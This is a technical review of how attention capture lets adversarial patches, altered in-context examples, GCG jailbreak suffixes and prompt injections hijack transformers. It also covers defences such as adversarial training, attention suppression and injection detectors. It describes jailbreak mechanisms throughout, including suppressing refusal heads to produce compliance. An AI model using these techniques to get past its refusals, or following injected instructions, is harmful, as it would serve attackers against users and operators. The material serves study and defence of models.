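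Varre and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training with softmax can produce a sink even when the task does not need one. In their model, if every position has the same target, every position ends up with all its weight on the same token. They point out that a head could also produce a constant output by spreading its weight over many tokens. They also trained small transformers to complete a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, and counted the heads that gave the first token over 90% of their weight where the text was random. These heads were more common when the weights were positive and summed to a fixed total. The two explanations could both be true, since a pattern that training produces for one reason can be useful for another.

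An attention sink protects only a little against an inserted token. If the sink holds a share $p$ of the attention weight, a new token's score must be $-\ln(1-p)$ higher to get the same weight it would get without the sink. For example, among 1,000 tokens that score zero, a sink with a score of 9.1 holds 90% of the weight but raises the required score by only 2.3.

Longer sequences also dilute the sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the measured strength of the first token as a sink tends to fall as the sequence gets longer. With the same scores and 10,000 other tokens, the sink's share drops from 90% to 47%, and the sink raises the score that an inserted token needs by only 0.6.

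## Attention capture in image and regression transformers

To capture attention in practice, an attacker needs an ordinary input, such as image pixels, that produces a high enough score inside the network. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found such pixels for image transformers in *Give Me Your Attention*. Their attacker knows all the model's parameters and can repaint one small square of the image without having to hide the change. When the square lines up with the model's patch grid, it determines exactly one token. This replaces a token instead of adding one, but the capture formula still applies, with $Z$ summed over the remaining tokens.

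### Three conditions that make capture easier

The first experiment uses a single attention head and random tokens instead of an image. Each entry of each token comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. The query matrix is $-w$ times the identity and the key matrix is $w$ times the identity. The attacker can change each entry of one token by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token at least 0.99 of their attention weight.

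The smallest $\epsilon$ that worked fell when any of three quantities grew: the weight scale $w$, the number of entries $d_k$, or the distance of $\mu$ from zero. A short calculation shows why. If $\mu$ is positive, a strong attack subtracts $\epsilon$ from every entry of the token. Its scaled score with the query of token $x_j$ then rises by

$$\frac{w^2\epsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_k x_{jk}=w^2\epsilon\,(\mu\sqrt{d_k}+g_j),$$

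where $g_j$ is a random number, typically of size 1, that differs from query to query. With $w=\mu=1$ and 200 tokens, the score has to rise by about 11 to take 0.99 of a typical query's weight. That requires $\epsilon\approx1.4$ when $d_k=64$ but only about 0.4 when $d_k=768$.

When $\mu=0$, only $g_j$ remains. It is negative for half of the queries, so the same shift that attracts one half repels the other. Lovisotto and colleagues describe this geometrically. Off-centre inputs put the queries and keys in separate clusters, so a key can move towards all the queries at once, but when the clusters overlap, a key that moves closer to some queries moves away from others. Larger projection weights help the attacker up to a point, because they multiply both the attacker's gain and the gaps between the existing scores by $w^2$.

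Trained image transformers tend to meet all three conditions. Their keys have many entries. The learned shift in normalization layers and the bias vectors that many implementations add to queries and keys keep inputs off-centre. The projection weights also grow during training. The table gives the largest singular value of $W^Q W^{K\top}$, which is the largest factor by which this product can stretch a vector. ViT-B and DeiT-B are image classifiers with the same architecture but different training, and DETR is an object detector.

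| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR, random weights | DETR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 61.0 | 175.3 | 1.27 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.8 | 54.2 | 1.25 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.8 | 28.7 | 1.26 | 29.3 |

Like $R^2\gamma$ in BERT and GPT-2, these values describe the most favourable direction. They show that capture is possible, but not that any real patch can reach that direction.

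### Why ordinary attacks miss part of the weakness

The usual way to find a harmful patch is to compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, take a small step that increases the loss, and repeat. Each attention head's output is a product of attention weights and values, so the gradient passes through the head along two paths. Lovisotto and colleagues compared these paths in several models and found that, in most layers, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. The gap narrowed in the last layers. In layer 12 of the small ViT-T, the gradient through the weights was 0.44 times the size of the gradient through the values.

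Gradient-based attacks can miss attention capture because the softmax is nearly flat when a token has little weight. If a token has 0.1% of the weight, raising its score by 10 would give it 96%, but a linear estimate from the gradient predicts only 1.1%. An attack that follows the gradient therefore does little to raise the patch's attention weight and mostly changes what the patch contributes through its value. A test that relies on such an attack can overestimate the model's safety.

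Their alternative, Attention-Fool, adds a second objective, the average score between all queries and the patch's key before the softmax. This score is a plain dot product, so its gradient does not vanish. They combine the scores across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, so the attack can concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. One variant targets only the query of the class token, an extra token that these classifiers use to make their prediction.

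They also had to rescale queries and keys to an average length of 1 in each head, so that the scores of different heads were comparable. Without this step, the attack only lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 81.6%.

### From one patch to a wrong answer

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner. The patch covers 0.5% of a standard image and 0.17% of the larger images that two of the models take. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Momentum, a common improvement to the search, averages the gradient over several steps. The last column gives results with the class-token objective added to the ordinary loss.

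| Model | No attack | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, momentum | Attention-Fool, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

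One patch can therefore bring an image transformer's accuracy close to zero, but the attention objective explains only part of the drop. ViT-T's accuracy fell to zero without the objective, and momentum alone lowered ViT-B's from 13.5% to 3.1%. The objective's contribution is clearest with the plain search, where it lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. Its placement also matters. Patch-Fool, a concurrent attack, maximizes the attention weights after the softmax, where the gradient is small, and its loss left ViT-B at 17.5%.

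Every transformer did worse than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner of the image. But when the patch moved to the centre, ResNet-50 dropped to 31.1%, while the transformers' results changed little. In a convolutional network, a patch first affects nearby positions, whereas attention connects it to every position from the first layer.

The experiments on DETR separate capture from other effects more clearly. DETR runs a convolutional network first and then a transformer on its output. The attack tried to make the detector miss objects by targeting one token out of at least 625, or at least 2,500 in the versions with doubled resolution. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored any detection box more than half covered by the patch, so they measured damage elsewhere in the image. The table gives the mean average precision, the standard detection score out of 100, on 100 images with a 64 × 64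 pixel patch covering less than 0.64% of each image.

| DETR version | No attack | Ordinary loss | Both objectives | Attention objective only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| ResNet-50, doubled resolution | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, doubled resolution | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

The attack in the last column used only the scores in the transformer's first layer and no information about the detections, yet it did more damage than the ordinary loss in all four versions. Drawing attention to one token is thus enough to break this detector, which is the most direct evidence in these experiments that capture causes the errors. The effect depends on patch size. At 48 × 48 pixels, the attention objective alone did no better than the ordinary loss on either ResNet-50 version, though it still did much better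 on both ResNet-101 versions.

### One altered example in a regression prompt

Language models can often learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers study this in-context learning with small transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt is generated from its own hidden weight vector $w$ and contains example inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i=w^\top x_i$, followed by a final input $x_q$ whose label the model must predict.

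Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker who can alter one example can make a simplified transformer predict any number. The model has one attention layer without a softmax. From earlier work on how such a model trains, its prediction for $M$ examples reduces to

$$\hat y=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q,$$

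where $W$ combines the trained matrices. Here $x_i^\top Wx_q$ acts as the attention score and $y_i$ as the value. The formula is the same as taking one step of gradient descent (preconditioned by $W$) on the examples, starting from a weight vector of zero.

Suppose the attacker replaces the first example and wants the answer $y_{\text{bad}}$. Write $u=Wx_q$ and let $S=\sum_{i\ge2}y_i\,x_i^\top u$ be the total contribution of the untouched examples. The altered example has to satisfy

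$$y_{\text{adv}}\,x_{\text{adv}}^\top u=M\,y_{\text{bad}}-S.$$

The attacker can pick the input and solve for the label, or pick any nonzero label and solve for the input:

$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-S}{x_{\text{adv}}^\top u},\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-S}{y_{\text{adv}}\,\|u\|^2}\,u.$$

The attack can fail only through a division by zero, which has probability zero because $W$ is never zero during training and $x_q$ is random. It therefore works at every stage of training.

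For example, let $W$ be the identity, $w=(1,2)$, and the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with labels 1, 2, 3 and −1. For the final input $(1,1)$, the model predicts 2.25, but the correct answer is 3. The last three examples contribute $S=8$. To force the answer −5, the attacker needs the first example to contribute $4\times(-5)-8=-28$. The attacker can do this by changing its label from 1 to −28, or by keeping the label and changing its input to $(-14,-14)$.

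Either change is easy to spot. The attack alters few examples, but the size of the change grows in proportion to $M$. Anwar and colleagues guarantee that either the input or the label can look like those of the other examples, but they do not guarantee both at once.

This result is also not attention capture, because without a softmax the altered example takes no weight from the others. Instead, it adds a term large enough to outweigh them. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the learned algorithm, which has no way to recognize and discard outliers. They note that ordinary least squares, the textbook method for regression, has a similar problem even though it doesn't use attention.

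### Larger models and adversarial training

They next attacked transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, which have a softmax, on prompts with 40 examples and inputs of 20 entries. No formula gives the attack for these models, so they searched for it using gradients. In a model with eight layers, changing the input of a single example usually brought the prediction very close to the attacker's target. Changing only labels usually required several examples, unlike in the linear model. Least squares showed the same difference, so the softmax need not be the cause. They compared predictions, not attention weights, so the results don't show whether the altered examples captured any heads.

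Anwar and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which the models train on altered prompts, either from the start or for 100,000 further steps after 500,000 ordinary ones. The two schedules worked about equally well. Training against changes to three examples gave considerable protection against changes to seven, especially when the changes affected inputs. Training on label attacks gave only modest protection against input attacks, and vice versa. Ordinary accuracy fell moderately with training on label attacks and very slightly with training on input attacks.

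Longer prompts made the models more robust when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share of them. Hahn's results on exchanged symbols have the same form.

Adding layers brought no consistent improvement. By contrast, *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that transformers resist misleading examples better when they are deeper or trained on longer prompts. In that analysis, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, and deeper models learn to take smaller steps, so a few misleading examples barely move the classifier from its starting point. The results may disagree because the misleading examples in that analysis follow a fixed distribution, whereas Anwar and colleagues optimized theirs against each model.

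### Training on short suffixes against long ones

The altered examples in Anwar and colleagues' theorem can be arbitrarily large, but an attacker who types tokens from a finite vocabulary cannot make them so. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* and limit the size of each change. Their prompts contain $N$ ordinary examples followed by a suffix of $M$ more. The attacker can move each suffix input by at most $\epsilon$ but cannot change the labels, and tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible. A linear transformer is trained against suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and then tested against suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$.

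The exact training problem is hard to solve, so they minimize an upper bound on it, for which they find the final weights in closed form. If the inputs have $d$ independent entries with variance 1, the matrix $W$ in the prediction formula becomes a single number $c$ times the identity, with

$$\frac1{c(M)}=\frac{N+M+1+d}{N+M}+\frac{\epsilon^2d\,M^2}{(N+M)^2}$$

evaluated at $M=M_{\text{train}}$. On an unaltered prompt, the average prediction is $c$ times the correct answer. For $N=400$, $d=20$ and $\epsilon^2=20$, $c$ is 0.95 without adversarial training, 0.78 with suffixes of 10 examples and 0.06 with suffixes of 100. The linear transformer thus becomes robust by shrinking all its answers towards zero, which makes altered examples matter less and genuine ones too.

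Their bound on the error under attack, in the same special case, is

$$2d\left(1+\frac{c(M_{\text{train}})^2}{c(M_{\text{test}})}\right).$$

For general inputs, and under assumptions about the sizes of $M$ and $\epsilon$, Fu and colleagues simplify the bound to three terms of order $d$, $d^2/N$ and $N^2M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$. The last term depends on the suffix lengths only through the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so it stays at order $N^2$ if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows like $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. They conclude that training on suffixes of length about $\sqrt M$ is enough to protect against suffixes of length $M$.

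"Suffices" here means only that the simplified bound stops growing with $M$. The table gives the unsimplified bound for the same $N$, $d$ and $\epsilon$.

| Attack length | No adversarial training | Training at the square root | Training at full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 128 | 119 | 56 |
| 100 | 655 | 450 | 42 |
| 400 | 3,688 | 1,095 | 40 |

Training at the square root of the attack length helps, but the bound still grows ninefold as the attack gets longer, and it stays far above the bound for training at full length. This is hard to see in the simplified version because $N^2$ is 160,000 here. The bound is also always at least $2d$, which is 40, while a model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would have an error of only $d/2$, or 10. The trained model's true error may be much lower than the bound, but the theorem does not show that the model does anything useful under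 attack.

The evidence for the claim therefore comes mainly from the experiments with language models. Fu and colleagues used five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens with GCG, a search method that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens, and trained each model to refuse the resulting prompts while still answering harmless ones. They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens and measured how often the attack succeeded on 100 harmful requests. This gave 48 combinations of training and attack length for each model and attack method.

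With GCG as the test attack, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at more than 0.7 in all five models, including 0.76 in Llama-3 and 0.87 in Qwen2.5. Results were mixed for four other suffix attacks. For GCQ, the correlation was about 0.7 in Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but zero in Llama-3. For BEAST, it was 0.58 in Qwen2.5 and 0.26 in Llama-3, which was not significant. The other two attacks mostly showed no correlation because adversarial training had reduced their success rate to nearly zero, so it varied little.

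These correlations are weak evidence for the square root in particular. Any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would give similar results. Over the 48 combinations of lengths, the correlation between $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ and the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ is 0.96, so results that fit one well will also fit the other fairly well.

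The practical finding is better supported. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. It also took less time than training on longer suffixes. For Vicuna, it took 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. After training, the models gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary requests.

The training also protected against some attacks that do not use suffixes. DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes, succeeded on 76% of requests against the original Vicuna and on none after training with 20 tokens. The success rate of PAIR, in which one language model rewrites the request until another complies, fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna, and longer training suffixes did not lower it further.

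Fu and colleagues updated only the query and key matrices, through small trainable additions to them. Because the value matrices and feed-forward layers stayed fixed, all the robustness the models gained came from changes in how attention weights form. However, Fu and colleagues did not compare this with training other parts of the network, and changing the queries and keys could help a model recognize harmful requests without preventing capture.

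### How far a linear model stands in for a language model

Fu and colleagues defend the analogy by representing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a blank padding token with an adversarial one then moves the vector a distance of $\sqrt2$, which resembles moving a suffix example by at most $\epsilon$. They acknowledge that the regression attack only has to make the answer wrong, while a suffix attack on a chat model is meant to produce a specific harmful answer.

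The missing softmax is a larger gap, particularly for a claim about length. In the linear model, each altered example adds its own term to the prediction, so doubling the number of equally altered examples doubles their combined effect. Under a softmax, the attention weights have a fixed total, so the effect levels off as the altered examples take up most of it. A result about how robustness scales with suffix length in one model may therefore not hold in the other. The training objectives also differ. The linear model's objective has no separate term that rewards good answers to unaltered prompts, so nothing stops the model from shrinking its answers almost to zero.

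Newer theory still relies on the linear model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, use it to analyze training in which the attacker changes token vectors directly instead of searching for text. Their bound improves as the permitted change grows and depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, so they add a penalty on those values when training language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) instead studies attacks that alter the final input and leave the in-context examples clean.

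Anwar and colleagues tested whether weaknesses found in the linear model carry over to one with a softmax. They applied the attacks from their formulas to GPT-2-style transformers of several depths, trained on the same regression task. The predictions became much less accurate but did not move to the attacker's chosen value. Attacks also did not transfer reliably between GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting weights. They transferred well between models with three or six layers, but progressively worse between larger ones.

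## How adversarial suffixes and injected text use attention in language models

Adversarial suffixes found by automated search are usually meaningless to a reader, but a suffix found for one harmful request often makes a chat model answer other harmful requests too.

On the attention-specific account, a suffix works by drawing attention weight away from the request. Researchers can record the weights during attacks and check whether this shift accompanies success, but a suffix that works for some other reason might also draw attention as a side effect. Stronger evidence comes from blocking attention inside the model, copying it from another prompt or scaling it down, and checking whether the answer changes.

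### Blocking and copying attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes of 20 tokens for Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model. They combined these with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes came from 300 searches and include intermediate results, so they are less varied than 1,200 independent suffixes would be. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.65 or higher counted as successful attacks. The researchers call the percentage of requests on which a suffix works its universality. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest had 20% to 60%. They checked their key results on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 suffixes for each.

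Chat models wrap every message in template tokens, which are fixed tokens that mark where a turn begins and ends. A few of them stand between the suffix and the model's answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma2-2B and blocked these last template tokens from attending to the suffix, setting the attention scores to minus infinity in every layer, as a causal mask does. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking later tokens, such as the opening words of the answer, from attending to the suffix made an attack fail only occasionally.

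This first result is almost guaranteed. The causal mask already prevents the suffix from changing the vectors of the request, which comes before it. If the template tokens cannot attend to the suffix either, the model begins its answer nearly as if the suffix were absent, and it refuses. In a harder test, the answer already began with an agreeing phrase, so the model did not have to produce one. The rest of the answer could still attend to the suffix directly, yet for most suffixes, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The suffix must therefore pass something to the template tokens beyond the cue to begin with "Sure".

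In the opposite test, Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one a failed attack and the other a successful one. They copied the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens helped slightly more. Attention's outputs at a handful of positions are therefore usually enough for a jailbreak. But these outputs also contain information from the request and the template, so the experiment does not isolate the suffix's contribution.

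### The dominance score

To measure that part, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions. Within a head, the contribution of a token is its value, multiplied by its attention weight and the head's output matrix. Write $Y_i$ for the sum of token $i$'s contributions over all heads of a layer, and $Y=\sum_iY_i$ for the layer's whole attention output. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

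$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle\sum_{i\in T}Y_i,\;Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2},$$

where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. It is the share of the output that comes from the group, measured along the output's own direction. The scores of all tokens sum to 1, although a single score can be negative or exceed 1.

An invented example with one head and two-number vectors shows how the score differs from the attention weight.

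| Token group | Attention weight | Value after the output matrix | Contribution | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.60 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.09 |
| Request | 0.10 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.01 |
| Suffix | 0.30 | (10, −1) | (3, −0.3) | 0.90 |

The start marker gets most of the attention weight but contributes little to the output because its value vector is short, as is typical of attention sinks. The suffix gets half as much weight and produces nearly all of the output.

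The score can understate an important contribution, as the request's row shows. Suppose that later layers refuse whenever the second number is large. The request adds 0.5 to it and the suffix subtracts 0.3, so the request is the only source of the refusal signal, yet its dominance score is 1%. The total output, (3.3, 0.2), is almost entirely in the first number, so the score barely reflects contributions to the second. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that they studied how much a suffix contributes, and that the particular directions it strengthens have yet to be explored.

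With this score they compared six kinds of suffix, all of roughly 20 tokens, on 30 harmful requests:

- random words or characters,
- irrelevant facts,
- formatting directions,
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless,
- forceful instructions to begin by agreeing, a known form of hand-written jailbreak,
- GCG suffixes.

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds. The request's score was also far lower with GCG suffixes, particularly when the attack succeeded. In one example traced through the layers, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7 and the suffix took over after layer 15.

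The hand-written jailbreaks in the comparison did not have this excess, so extreme dominance seems to be characteristic of GCG suffixes rather than of jailbreaks in general.

### Stronger suffixes dominate more

Suffixes with higher dominance scores also tend to be more universal. For 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of harmful requests and compared it with the share of requests on which the suffix worked. The rank correlation was highest between layers 18 and 21, reaching 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). There was no correlation in the first and last layers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62, at layer 21.

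A rank correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranking, so other factors explain most of why one suffix is better than another. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because suffixes from different stages of one search are not independent.

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model refused, to check whether high dominance merely accompanies prompts the model is about to answer. The relationship persisted, so a generally effective suffix dominates the template tokens even when it fails on the request at hand.

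Some attacks deliberately target attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes made to draw more attention worked, on average, on more requests in all three models. This is closer to causal evidence than the correlation is, though changing how a suffix is made can also alter its other properties.

### Suppressing the strongest contributions

The most direct causal test is to weaken the contributions themselves. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked all contributions from the user's tokens to the final template tokens, across all heads and layers, by attention weight. They multiplied the top 1% by 0.1 while the model generated its answer. The method does not require knowing which tokens form a suffix, so it can be used on any prompt.

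The table gives the results in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model on 805 ordinary requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

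The models all start at 60% because Ben-Tov and colleagues drew 60% of each model's 1,500 prompts from successful attacks, 20% from failures and 20% from borderline cases. Ordinary answers changed more than the quality scores suggest. Their word overlap with the original answers averaged between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 means identical.

The suppression happens after the softmax, so removing weight from one token does not increase the weight on any other. The request's contribution does not increase in the layer where the suppression acts, yet most attacks fail. This suggests that the attacks depend on the information the suffix adds to the template tokens, and that the loss of attention to the request does not fully explain their success.

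All the suffixes came from searches against unprotected models, so the table does not cover an attacker who searches against a model with suppression switched on.

### Attention to the request in other attacks

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured attention to the harmful request rather than to the suffix in four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each head, they divided the total weight that the prompt's last token gives to the request by the total when the request appears alone. A ratio of 0.3 means that the request keeps 30% of the attention it gets on its own.

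On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same kind of drop across 100 harmful requests. The ratio starts below 1 because even an ineffective suffix receives some attention weight. By the capture formula, if the existing scores stay the same, the suffix's scaled scores must rise by about 2.2 for the ratio to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. That rise is well within the range of scores that Veličković and colleagues found on ordinary text.

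Hu and colleagues also tested whether two attacks that surround or precede the request with readable text have the same effect. These attacks do not progress gradually from failure to success, so the researchers created a progression by replacing a random share of the added words with the letter "x". When more of the added text remained, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. Two existing defences that alter the prompt reduced successful attacks and increased attention to the request.

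These results are all correlations. Restoring the added text changes everything the text does to the model, so any other feature that helps an attack would change along with attention. Hu and colleagues also tried a defence that sharpens the softmax, but they say it could work in either of two ways. It may return the model's attention to the request, or it may fix attention so firmly on the surrounding text that the model overlooks the request and gives an irrelevant answer.

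### Adversarial tokens before the request

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found attacks that succeed while the model attends mostly to the request. They ran GCG on five chat models of about seven billion parameters, placing the adversarial tokens either after the request, as usual, or before it. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each placement succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

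| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 91 |

Neither position is better on every model. Eddoubi and colleagues then averaged, layer by layer, the attention weights from the answer tokens to the adversarial tokens and to the request. With a suffix, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens, which agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues. When the adversarial tokens came before the request, most layers attended mainly to the request, even though the attacks succeeded. Eddoubi and colleagues plot this for Llama-2-7B and report the same trend in the other models.

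This is consistent with the drop in attention that Hu and colleagues measured, but it rules out one simple version of the attention-specific account, in which a successful attack always takes most of the attention. A request whose share of attention falls from 60% to 30% still gets more than adversarial tokens that hold 10%.

The causal mask is a likely reason for the difference. Tokens placed before the request can change the request's vectors, because every token of the request can attend to them. Suppose that in one layer the request's tokens give 40% of their weight to the adversarial tokens, and that in the next layer the final position gives 80% of its weight to the request and 5% to the adversarial tokens. The adversarial tokens then receive 5% of the final position's weight directly and $0.8\times0.4=32\%$ through the request. An attention map of the second layer alone would show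 the final position attending mostly to the request. This arithmetic is rough, because it treats weight as influence and ignores the residual stream, which carries each token's original vector forward.

A suffix cannot influence the answer through the request's tokens, because they cannot attend to it. Its influence can reach the answer only through the tokens that follow it, so attention to the suffix is a better guide to its influence than attention is for tokens placed before the request. The dominance score does not capture the indirect influence of those earlier tokens, because it attributes a contribution to the position that passes it on. Anything adversarial tokens had written into the request's vectors would therefore count as the request's own contribution.

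Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention from the answer tokens, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the decisive step happens earlier, at the template tokens. If the same is true of tokens placed before the request, the main effect happened before the point Eddoubi and colleagues measured. Repeating the blocking experiments with tokens in that position would settle whether a hidden route through the request exists, but nobody has done this yet.

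### Heads that attend and heads that matter

A head can also give a token a large attention weight but have little effect on the output, because later layers may not use what the head writes or may recover the same information from other heads. Srivastava and Panda tested this on the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's message. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, they found the heads that give the system prompt the largest share of their attention while the model answers. One such head in Mistral-7B gave it about three quarters of its attention.

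Srivastava and Panda tested whether refusal depends on these heads by setting the outputs of up to 20 of them to zero. At most one refusal changed in each model, out of 39 to 50. They then inserted tokens that draw these layers' attention away from the system prompt, and 36% of 200 harmful requests succeeded on Mistral-7B and 30% on Llama-3-8B. Only 1% succeeded on Gemma-2-9B, even though attention to the system prompt in the targeted layers fell by 46% on average.

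Srivastava and Panda argue that other parts of the network can make up for a missing head but cannot detect a head that passes on the wrong information. That fits the formula for a captured head, whose output moves towards the inserted token's value instead of vanishing. However, the comparison is flawed because the inserted tokens affect every head in the network, while the removal affected only 20, so the successes need not have come through those heads. The Gemma result also calls for caution, since a model can keep refusing after losing nearly half its attention to the safety instructions in those layers.

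Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, chose attention heads by what they write instead of where they attend. They built on Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, which one can find by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Yin and colleagues traced this direction back through the heads' matrices in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured how much each head adds to it.

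One study compared harmful requests that the model refused with versions of the same requests that used several kinds of attack to get past the refusal. Only 2% to 3% of about 10,000 attack attempts produced such a pair, yielding 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, signal refusal on plain harmful requests but almost stop doing so under attack. Others, in the middle layers, signal refusal even more strongly under attack than on the plain requests. A model can therefore comply with a request while some of its heads still mark the prompt as harmful.

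Suppressing eight of the early heads made a model comply with more than 95% of requests it had previously refused, without any adversarial text. This is causal evidence that losing a few heads can produce a jailbreak. It does not establish that real attacks succeed for this reason, and Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is sufficient. Removing the middle-layer heads substantially weakened the harm signal in those layers, which supports the view that those heads produce it.

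Both studies use Llama-3-8B. Removing 20 heads that attend strongly to the system prompt had almost no effect on the model, while suppressing eight heads that write the refusal signal undid its refusals. A head's attention to the safety instructions is therefore a poor predictor of whether refusal depends on that head.

The persistent signal in the middle layers can be consistent with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that the request loses influence, because the signal need not come from the request. When Yin and colleagues traced it to individual tokens, they found that the middle-layer heads responded more strongly to the attack text than to the request. The dominance score might also miss the signal if it is perpendicular to most of what the suffix writes, as in the example above.

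### Injected instructions

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow it instead of the user's instruction. Most injections are ordinary sentences, so researchers can use them to test whether readable text draws attention the way optimized suffixes do.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to the original instruction in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When the data contained an injection, this attention dropped sharply in some heads and moved to the injected instruction. Types of injection that succeeded more often lowered the total attention to the original instruction more.

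The effect is concentrated in very few heads. Hung and colleagues selected a head only if its attention to the instruction differed between clean and attacked text by at least four standard deviations on each side. About three of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads passed. The search used only 30 generated sentences and one crude injection.

Averaging the selected heads' attention to the instruction gives an attack detector. Its AUROC is the probability that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 with every model on one collection of injections, and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. On the second collection, using all the heads of Llama-3-8B instead of the selected ones would have lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82.

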